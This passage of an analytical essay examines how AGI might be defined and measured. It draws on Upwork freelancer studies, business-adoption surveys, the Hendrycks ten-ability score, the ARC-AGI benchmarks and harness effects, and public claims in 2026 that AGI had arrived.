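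Other test designers don't aim for a representative sample. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from the O*NET database of occupations. The paper argues that AI's effects are very uneven, and that much work doesn't justify the price of the best models. Its own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where Kan and colleagues expect the most capable models to matter most, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the best models but a poor way to test whether AI can do "most economically valuable work", because a model could pass every task in GDPx and be unable to do the jobs that most people have.

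## Upwork and the gap between work AI can do and work it does

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI could complete freelance projects, but a definition of AGI by deployment would count only the work that clients have AI do. Changes in deployment should show early on Upwork, whose freelancers supplied most of the index's projects. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, points out that a company that no longer needs a translator has to decide whether to dismiss one, whereas a client on Upwork doesn't post the next job.

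### Fewer contracts and cheaper freelancers

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. All had opened at least one contract in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Each freelancer has an AI exposure score based on their category of work. The score is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model alone could help people do in half the time or less, at the same quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

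Siddiq and Zhang compared how contracts changed after ChatGPT in exposed and unexposed categories, so anything that affected both equally, such as a recession, cancels out. Contracts in the most exposed category fell by about 7.0% relative to an unexposed one, and by 9.6% in the last year of the data. These percentages are approximate because freelancers had no contracts in more than half of the quarters, so Siddiq and Zhang had to add one to every count before taking logarithms.

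An earlier study found a larger effect. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, postings for easily automated work fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work after ChatGPT's launch. That study counted job postings, while Siddiq and Zhang counted contracts won by established freelancers. Their data also left out anyone who had closed their account by March 2026, which would hide part of the fall if freelancers in exposed categories were more likely to leave.

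Siddiq and Zhang also examined which freelancers got the work. For each quarter, they predicted a freelancer's contracts from four parts of the profile: self-description, education and experience, ratings and feedback, and hourly rate. To measure each part's contribution, they fitted the model with every combination of the four and averaged the difference that part made. After ChatGPT, the combined contribution of the first three fell by 7.8% in the most exposed categories relative to unexposed ones, while the contribution of hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

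The 7.8% is weaker evidence than it looks. The four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so a fall in demand had to lower at least one of them, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. A profile also shows that its owner is a translator, so lower demand for all translators could reduce the profile's contribution even if clients cared about degrees as much as before.

A better test compares the half of freelancers whose profiles had helped them most before ChatGPT with the other half. By the last year of the data, the ratio of the first half's contracts to the second half's had fallen about 10% further in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones. The ratio of expensive freelancers' contracts to cheap freelancers' had fallen about 8% further. Siddiq and Zhang think clients increasingly treat freelancers as interchangeable. If a novice with ChatGPT writes nearly as well as a veteran,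 clients have less reason to pay more for the veteran.

### What OpenAI and Upwork found

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients order on Upwork. Three of its authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork, and both companies have an interest in the result. OpenAI would rather not be seen as destroying jobs, and Upwork earns money when clients hire people. In April, Upwork also launched an app inside ChatGPT that guides users to its marketplace (Upwork, 2026). The study's conclusion that freelancers still have a role in technical work, creative production and finished deliverables suits both companies, though some of its figures are unfavorable to Upwork.

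Chin and colleagues had a language model sort about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 into Upwork's job categories. The last column of the table compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025.

| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork postings, first half of 2026 | Change in Upwork share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | +1.4 |
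| Software testing | 0.1% | 8.7% | +0.6 |
| Customer service and tech support | 6.5% | 1.2% | +0.1 |
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | −0.6 |
| Web and mobile design | 0.2% | 5.2% | −0.7 |

Mobile development gained the most, at 2.3 points, and web development lost the most, at 2.0. Over a longer period, from early 2023 to late 2025, 43 of 63 categories fitted a simple pattern of substitution, in which categories lost share on Upwork if people used ChatGPT for them relatively often and gained share if people used it relatively little. Some of the 20 exceptions may arise because the conversations are from individual consumer accounts, so the data would miss a company that designs its website with a different AI tool.

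A category's share of Upwork postings can rise even as its number of postings falls. Huxiu reports that total postings on Upwork fell by 19.1% in the first half of 2026. If that is right, and the comparison is with a year earlier, video and animation postings fell by about 6% even though their share rose from 8.6% to 10.0%. Mobile development postings would still have grown by about 14%.

Chin and colleagues also found that clients combine tasks differently when a job involves AI. Pairs of tasks that had appeared together in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4% in others. For example, a client might now ask one person to generate a video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics. Fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for other projects in the same category and month, but hourly rates were only 1.5%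 higher. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. So clients mostly seem to be buying bigger projects rather than paying higher hourly rates. Chin and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, since clients with big projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

Cheaper work can also attract more spending. Upwork (2026) reported in July that the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production had grown by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract had fallen by 13%. Together, these figures imply that spending rose by about 65% (1.9 × 0.87 = 1.65). This resembles the case in which the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and a task's share of spending grows as the task gets cheaper. But the contracts may have become smaller, and new tools may have created demand that didn't exist at any price. For writing, clients apparently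 spend less on freelancers, though they may be getting more writing done.

### Why a fall in demand is not an automation fraction

Vollna, a company that tracks Upwork postings, counted 32% fewer writing jobs in 2025, according to Huxiu. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI now does 32% of that writing. Suppose clients used to buy 100 articles a month from freelancers and now buy 70. Several things could have happened:

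- The clients decided that 30 of the articles weren't worth having. AI has replaced nobody, and its share of the articles is zero.
- They produce those 30 articles with AI, so its share is 30%.
- Articles have become so cheap that they produce 230 with AI. Its share is 230 out of 300, or 77%.

Demand for freelancers falls by 30% in each case. Freelancers can use AI too, so clients could keep buying 100 articles a month from them while AI wrote nearly all of the articles. A record of contracts would then show no automation.

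The 7.0% in Siddiq and Zhang's study is even further from an automation fraction, because it measures a difference between categories. If AI reduced demand equally in translation and photography, their method would show no effect. Clients are also bundling tasks in new ways, so a contract in 2026 represents a different amount and mix of work than one in 2022.

### Adoption in the wider economy

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had was 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which relays the bureau's data. Large firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated an average of 40.7% over six surveys for firms with at least 250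 employees.

Part of the growth since early 2025 comes from a change of definition. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks whether the firm uses AI in "any of its business functions", according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). A firm whose accountant used a chatbot could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

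Other counts are much higher. Ramp, a financial technology company, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that these figures measure different things in different groups. None of them measures the share of work AI does. If a quarter of firms used AI for 5% of their work, and all firms were the same size, AI would do just over 1% of the work overall.

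Most firms that use AI report little change in staffing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that between November 2025 and January 2026, 66% of the firms using AI did so only to help people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms made AI-related job cuts. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. Although 69% of the firms used AI, about 90% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

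Young workers may be an exception. In the 2025 paper "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that after generative AI became widely used, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to it fell relative to that of other workers. Employment of older people in the same jobs was stable or grew.

Economists dispute the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, so young programmers might have struggled even without ChatGPT. The Stanford economists tried to account for this by comparing jobs within the same company, which controls for anything that affects all of its staff equally, but not for a slump that affects only its junior programmers. AI could plausibly hurt young people without causing many layoffs. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses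 Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off, and skipped hires are hardest on people looking for a first job.

### Why firms don't use everything AI can do

Firms have to reorganise before faster work on one task leads to more finished work. Even if AI writes a program's code in half the time, someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

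Checking and repairing AI's work also costs money. Listings for such repairs on Freelancer.com, another marketplace, rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. One client offered an illustrator about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book, expecting each to take 15 minutes. The illustrator turned it down. At his rate of $65 an hour, $500 would have paid for about half an hour per picture. Another freelancer spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet. For a deck of about 100 cards, that comes to 200 to 300 hours.

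Clients also want someone to be responsible. They can withhold payment from a freelance lawyer who botches a contract, or sue, but may have much less recourse if they draft it themselves with a chatbot. This may be one reason contract law and immigration law both gained share on Upwork. In Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, 66% of clients expressed high trust in work by freelancers who use AI, compared with 26% for work by AI alone. Upwork profits when clients prefer freelancers, but clients have good reason to prefer them if nobody else will check the work.

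Finally, people can compete on price. Suppose a freelancer charges $40 for a job that AI can do for $30, including the cost of checking the work. The client uses AI, but if the freelancer drops the price to $25, the client hires the freelancer, even though the AI is as capable as before. The shift towards cheaper freelancers in exposed categories suggests that some of this may already be happening.

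### Whether deployment should be the criterion

The best argument for judging AI by its deployment is that deployment is stronger evidence than a test score. A developer can train a model on published test questions, and testers can choose tasks that suit it. But a client who keeps paying for AI to do work that people used to do has money at stake and has judged it good enough. That judgement covers things most tests leave out, such as vague instructions and what happens after delivery. GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one test of paid work and 6% on another, so someone might reasonably prefer to look at what firms do.

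Deployment figures can still be inflated. According to Upwork's April announcement, 94% of business leaders say their organisations require or encourage the use of AI tools, so some employees presumably use them because they have to. The growth in repair work also suggests that some clients give AI tools jobs they can't yet do. A count of the tasks given to AI would include those jobs, so a deployment test needs to count only work that people accepted and used.

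A more serious problem is that AI use can change independently of ability. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated in late 2025, using Census Bureau data, that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, although the models had not become less capable. Adoption then rose through 2026, so it would have been a mistake to treat the dip as a limit on what AI could do.

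Aguilera Briones objects that deployment also depends on laws and prices. Under a definition based on deployment, a system that could do every paid job would not count as AGI if the company that built it kept it from release because it was dangerous. That definition is no use to a government that wants a warning before such a system is released.

Deployment is therefore a good measure of whether AI has changed the economy, but a poor measure of what a system can do. If firms successfully have AI do most of the paid work of 2025 without people correcting it, AI can do that work. A lack of deployment is weaker evidence that AI can't, because the reason could be a weak model, an office that hasn't reorganized to use AI, a licensing rule, or a freelancer who charges only $25.

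## Tests of ability in place of work: the Hendrycks score and ARC-AGI

Other definitions of AGI are based on direct tests of ability, so they don't require a base year or wage data. One, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, adapts the tests psychologists give to people. Another, by the AI researcher François Chollet, depends on how efficiently a system learns things it wasn't prepared for. Chollet and others measure this with a series of puzzles and games called ARC-AGI.

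### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its authors complain that the term has become "a constantly moving goalpost", and propose a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models.

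The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which came from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. Psychologists gave many tests to many people and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. People who are good at repeating digits backwards, for example, tend to be good at other tasks that involve holding information in mind, so the theory treats these tasks as signs of one broad ability, working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the theory and gave each a weight of 10%.

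| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
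| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. Developers work around this by letting a model reread a very long record of earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength covers for a weakness, and argue that rereading won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

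In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can score a newer model, because the paper describes tasks and lets evaluators use the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. But two evaluators can reach different totals for the same model, and nobody has the authority to say which is right.

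### Equal weights and wage weights

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices, and the choice greatly affects the score. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. If those three abilities made up 60% of the total, GPT-5 would score 74%. Even with equal weights, the weight of mathematics depends on how the abilities are divided. If an evaluator merged the three into one and weighted the resulting eight equally, GPT-5 would score 47%.

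Wage weights at least reflect what people pay for, but they shift when machines make work cheaper. The equal weights in the Hendrycks score are more stable, because mathematics counts for 10% whatever happens to mathematicians' pay, but they are no better justified.

A system with full marks on every ability scores 100% however the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for that score, so their weights affect how close a system appears to be to AGI but not whether it qualifies. Under a definition that requires a system to do "most" work, or 90% of it, the weights given to different tasks can determine whether it qualifies.

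A threshold of 100% is more demanding than the phrase "a well-educated adult" suggests. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for hearing, and many other well-educated adults would lose points somewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the test, rather than someone with a college degree.

Tests based on differences between people may also divide up a machine's abilities in the wrong places. A person who can do calculus can almost always remember what happened yesterday, so psychologists can infer a lot about people from a few tests. GPT-5 could do calculus but couldn't remember what happened yesterday. A machine with full marks on all ten abilities might still lack something that nobody thought to test because every adult has it. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by including some very easy questions, such as what happens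 if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, but they can't eliminate it.

Hendrycks and colleagues state that the score measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and does not directly predict automation. A well-educated adult can't do most jobs without training, so a system could reach 100% without being able to do a surgeon's or a tax accountant's job. Using one adult as the standard avoids the unfairness of Nilsson's employment test, which compared one machine with the entire workforce. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The Center for AI Safety measured work separately with the Remote Labor Index, which it released in the same month.

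Togelius objects that economic definitions depend on a particular time and culture. That objection applies much less to the Hendrycks score, though it still applies to the part that tests general knowledge. Nobody in 1800 could have answered the sample questions about the Congress of Vienna and Iran's Guardian Council, but most of the other abilities would have made sense to test then.

### Chollet's definition

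In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. A system is more intelligent if it gains more skill from the same built-in knowledge and the same amount of experience, allowing for how much the new tasks differ from those it has already met. Skill alone isn't intelligence under this definition, because designers can produce any amount of it by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. Deep Blue, for example, was highly skilled at chess but could not have learned draughts.

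*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. An elderly judge might be slow to learn new software and still show great intelligence in court.

To measure learning efficiency, Chollet designed puzzles that require almost no knowledge. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a typical puzzle, the first grid might contain several green outlines, and the second might show the same outlines with the closed ones filled in yellow and those with a gap left empty. A person quickly sees that the rule is to fill the closed outlines, whatever their size or position. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones shouldn't help,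 and a few pairs don't provide enough data for the statistical learning that most AI relies on.

### Three versions in seven years

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and holds annual contests. The ratings in the table come from both contest entries and commercial models. The two are hard to compare because contest entries must run offline and their developers must publish them.

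| Version | Early scores | Latest scores | Why a successor followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, by the winner of the 2020 contest | 98%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reasoning models could solve most of the puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 0% to 1.3%, by several commercial models | 91.25%, by the winner of the 2026 contest | Developers could train models on masses of similar puzzles, and fixed puzzles don't test exploration |
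| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2% by Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% by GPT-6.2 Astra, in different set-ups | Its games have fixed rules and goals, so they don't test invention |

The winner in 2020 tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did badly for years, even as they grew much larger, until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether the score showed that o3 was intelligent or that the puzzles were a poor test of intelligence.

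ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but required several steps of reasoning. People took about five minutes per puzzle on average, up from 30 seconds. At launch, eWeek reported scores of 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.0% for Claude 3.7.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, argues that training eventually undermined both sets of puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. The test puzzles are then no longer very new to the model. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles in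 training, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score was due to them.

Aguilera Briones raises a related concern, that the tests may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The third version answers this only in part, because it replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that are still abstract and played on a 64-by-64 grid. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The private games used for scoring differ considerably from the public ones, which makes it harder to train for them.

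### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-3

The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people. For each level of a game that it completes, the score is roughly

(human moves / AI moves)²

The score for each level is the number of moves people need divided by the number the AI needs, squared. If people need 10 moves and the AI needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises systems that try moves at random. Later levels count for more, and a level the system doesn't finish scores zero.

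At launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The comparison is misleading because the two scores measure different things. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two solved it completely. The human score therefore means that every game was solved by someone, whereas the AI score also reflects how many moves the AI took. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but a fair average would still be below 100%, because many testers gave up or needed more moves than the benchmark number.

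### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games were the same but the harness was different. The harness is the software around the model that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. After each move, it keeps only the notes the model wrote in its reply and discards the model's private reasoning. The version that OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

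The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the record when it gets too long instead of deleting the oldest part. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with this harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Its best run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

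OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on both features. It argued that its products use these settings, so a test without them understates what customers get. ARC Prize replied in September that the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

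OpenAI's argument is better for judging what a system can do, since employers won't erase its memory after each step. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

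The foundation had said in March that it would not use a harness for official scores, because it had found that researchers could build their own knowledge of the games into one. With a harness from Duke University, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The adapter is different because OpenAI built its features for general use. Still, the foundation changed its rules in the machines' favour when it decided in September to publish both kinds of score, which weighs against the accusation that it moves the goalposts.

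The gap between harnesses has persisted. In the December results reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the Standard harness, at 81.2%.

### Efficient in moves, expensive in money

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human benchmark on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The benchmark for each level is the median number of moves among people who completed it, so people who gave up don't make it easier to beat.

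That run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved. Astra was about twice as efficient as people by number of moves, but it cost about 18 times as much per game as a person who solved it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes counting only moves as an "opinionated decision", and lists time, computing and data among the resources it could have counted. Chollet's definition doesn't need wages or a task basket, but it still requires someone to choose which resource to measure, and that choice can change whether AI or people rank as more efficient.

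The scores are also a poor measure of ability to do work. GPT-6.2 Astra got 100% on these games with an adapter, yet it fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. ARC-AGI's developers don't claim that the games resemble a job, but anyone who cares about AGI's economic effects still needs a separate test of work.

### A test its makers expect to replace

Sceptics of ARC-AGI can point out that whenever machines beat one version, its makers produce another that machines fail. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target". If designers search for whatever machines still can't do, machines will always do badly on the newest version. A launch score of 0.5% doesn't mean that AI had 0.5% of human ability, because the designers had selected games that AI played badly. Someone could equally design tests that are easy for machines but that people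 would always fail, such as multiplying 20-digit numbers in a second.

The defence is that ARC-AGI's makers announced all this in advance. In his December 2024 post about o3's score, Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this criterion, beating one version of the test is not enough to show that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize says it made clear at ARC-AGI-3's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it did not call Astra AGI in September.

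The dates support this defence. The foundation released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was four months old and its contest for that year was still running. The winner scored only 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the contest, described the coming games as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The foundation was therefore not moving the goalposts, because it was already building the replacement while machines were still failing the existing test.

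The requirement that ordinary people can solve the tasks also prevents the designers from staying ahead of AI by making the tasks arbitrarily hard, as they could with a test of research mathematics. There are signs that they now have less room to add difficulty. The average person took 30 seconds on a puzzle in the first version and five minutes in the second, and the median successful attempt at a game in the third took about eight minutes. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before a model scored above 85%, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months, if one counts Astra's score with the adapter.

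But it's unclear when the criterion has been met. If the designers can't think of a suitable task, AGI may have arrived, or they may not have been imaginative enough. Chollet doesn't specify how many people have to try, or for how long, before anyone can call it impossible to design one. He also doesn't define "easy", and two successes in ten attempts is a generous threshold. The foundation could fix much of this with a stopping rule, such as ending the series if a year of open submissions produces no task that most adults can do and the best models can't.

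According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and aim it at the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than the use of known ones. ARC Prize has also said it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Most people rarely invent anything important, and very few could improve an AI system. The series will still follow the rule Chollet announced, that tasks be "easy for humans", if ordinary people can solve the new ones without training, as they could the old ones. If only unusually inventive people can solve them, the makers will have replaced that rule with a stricter standard just as machines were catching up with the old one.

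## The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

Around the start of 2026, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. By the end of the year, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive had made similar claims about a later model, and Elon Musk had announced superintelligence. Of the four, apparently only Ball named a definition.

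### Opus 4.5 and the charter

Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, was among those who disagreed with Ball. She compared Opus 4.5 with the charter's definition and with Wikipedia's, which requires AI to match or surpass people "across virtually all cognitive tasks". She wrote that it couldn't, for example, run a vending machine at a profit, and she doubted that better software around the model would be enough to fix this. She said AI agents could beat experts at tasks done in one go but were still worse than people at learning on the job and remembering things over long periods.

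The vending machine failure is better evidence against Wikipedia's definition than against the charter's. A few such failures show that a system can't do "virtually all" cognitive tasks, but a system could fail at running a shop and still do "most" paid work. Cotra's point about memory and learning is a stronger reply to Ball, because nearly every job requires both. Opus 4.5 had also completed only 3.75% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and it couldn't do manual work, which the charter's definition includes.

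Cotra didn't think the argument was worth prolonging. She wrote that the term "AGI" "practically begs to be watered down" and proposed a different milestone for people to forecast.

When people on X began saying that Claude Code and GPT-5.3 were already AGI, Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, compared current systems with four prominent definitions and concluded that they met none. Two were the charter's definition and the ten-ability score by Hendrycks and colleagues. The third, Google DeepMind's "Competent" level, requires a system to match the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The fourth, from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, requires AI to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

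Todd listed things that AI still did worse than almost anyone. It couldn't manage a project that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. It also often failed at simple web navigation, coped badly with people trying to scam it, was a poor judge of how confident to be, and lost to children at Pokémon.

Todd interpreted the charter to mean that an employer would rather hire an AI than a person for "almost any job". This is stricter than the charter's "most", because an AI that was the better hire for 60% of jobs would meet the charter's wording but not Todd's. The difference probably didn't affect his verdict, but it could affect a verdict on a better system.

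Some people replied that the models were already intelligent enough and lacked only the right scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. Todd thought the models also lacked some skills, but he argued that even if scaffolding were the only gap, AGI wouldn't exist until somebody built it. That seems right for any definition based on work, since an employer can't use an agent that nobody has built.

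One of Todd's readers raised a similar problem with the human side of the comparison. A mathematician with modern software can do far more than one with a pencil and paper, so a definition that compares AI with "skilled humans" should specify which tools the humans have. None of Todd's four definitions does this in its short form.

Todd also had a practical reason for not using the term yet. He expects that a system able to do almost everything a person can would change the economy far more than today's tools do. If people hear that AGI is already here and see little change, they may conclude that AGI isn't a big deal. This concern isn't evidence about what the models can do.

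### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At a press briefing before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, which Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

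Brockman also predicted that in a couple of years people would date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He particularly praised Astra's ability to operate a computer, including filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. He was more direct in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

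AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman could have used the charter's definition, which was still on OpenAI's website. A vague idea of AGI can guide a company's mission, but if he used the term only in that vague sense, no evidence could show whether he was right about Astra.

The published results wouldn't have established whether AGI had arrived under the charter's definition either. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The AGI Society's incomplete list of results doesn't include GDPval, OpenAI's own comparison of AI with professionals. A new GDPval score would have been more relevant to "economically valuable work" than a mathematics score.

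Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, used the term AGI to launch a product. Siegler thought he was using it as a marketing term and was disappointed that OpenAI was so "flippant" about AGI. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Gary Marcus replied to Huang with criteria he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had already proposed. They listed ten very different tasks and said that the ability to do at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Huang could therefore have answered by showing which of the ten Astra could do. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose games Astra had just mastered in one set-up, also declined to call it AGI.

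Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, was one of two Australian researchers who gave Information Age different reasons for doubting that Astra was AGI. He was confident that someone could find a trivial task that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities, so one such failure would rule it out by his definition, but not by the charter's, which requires only "most".

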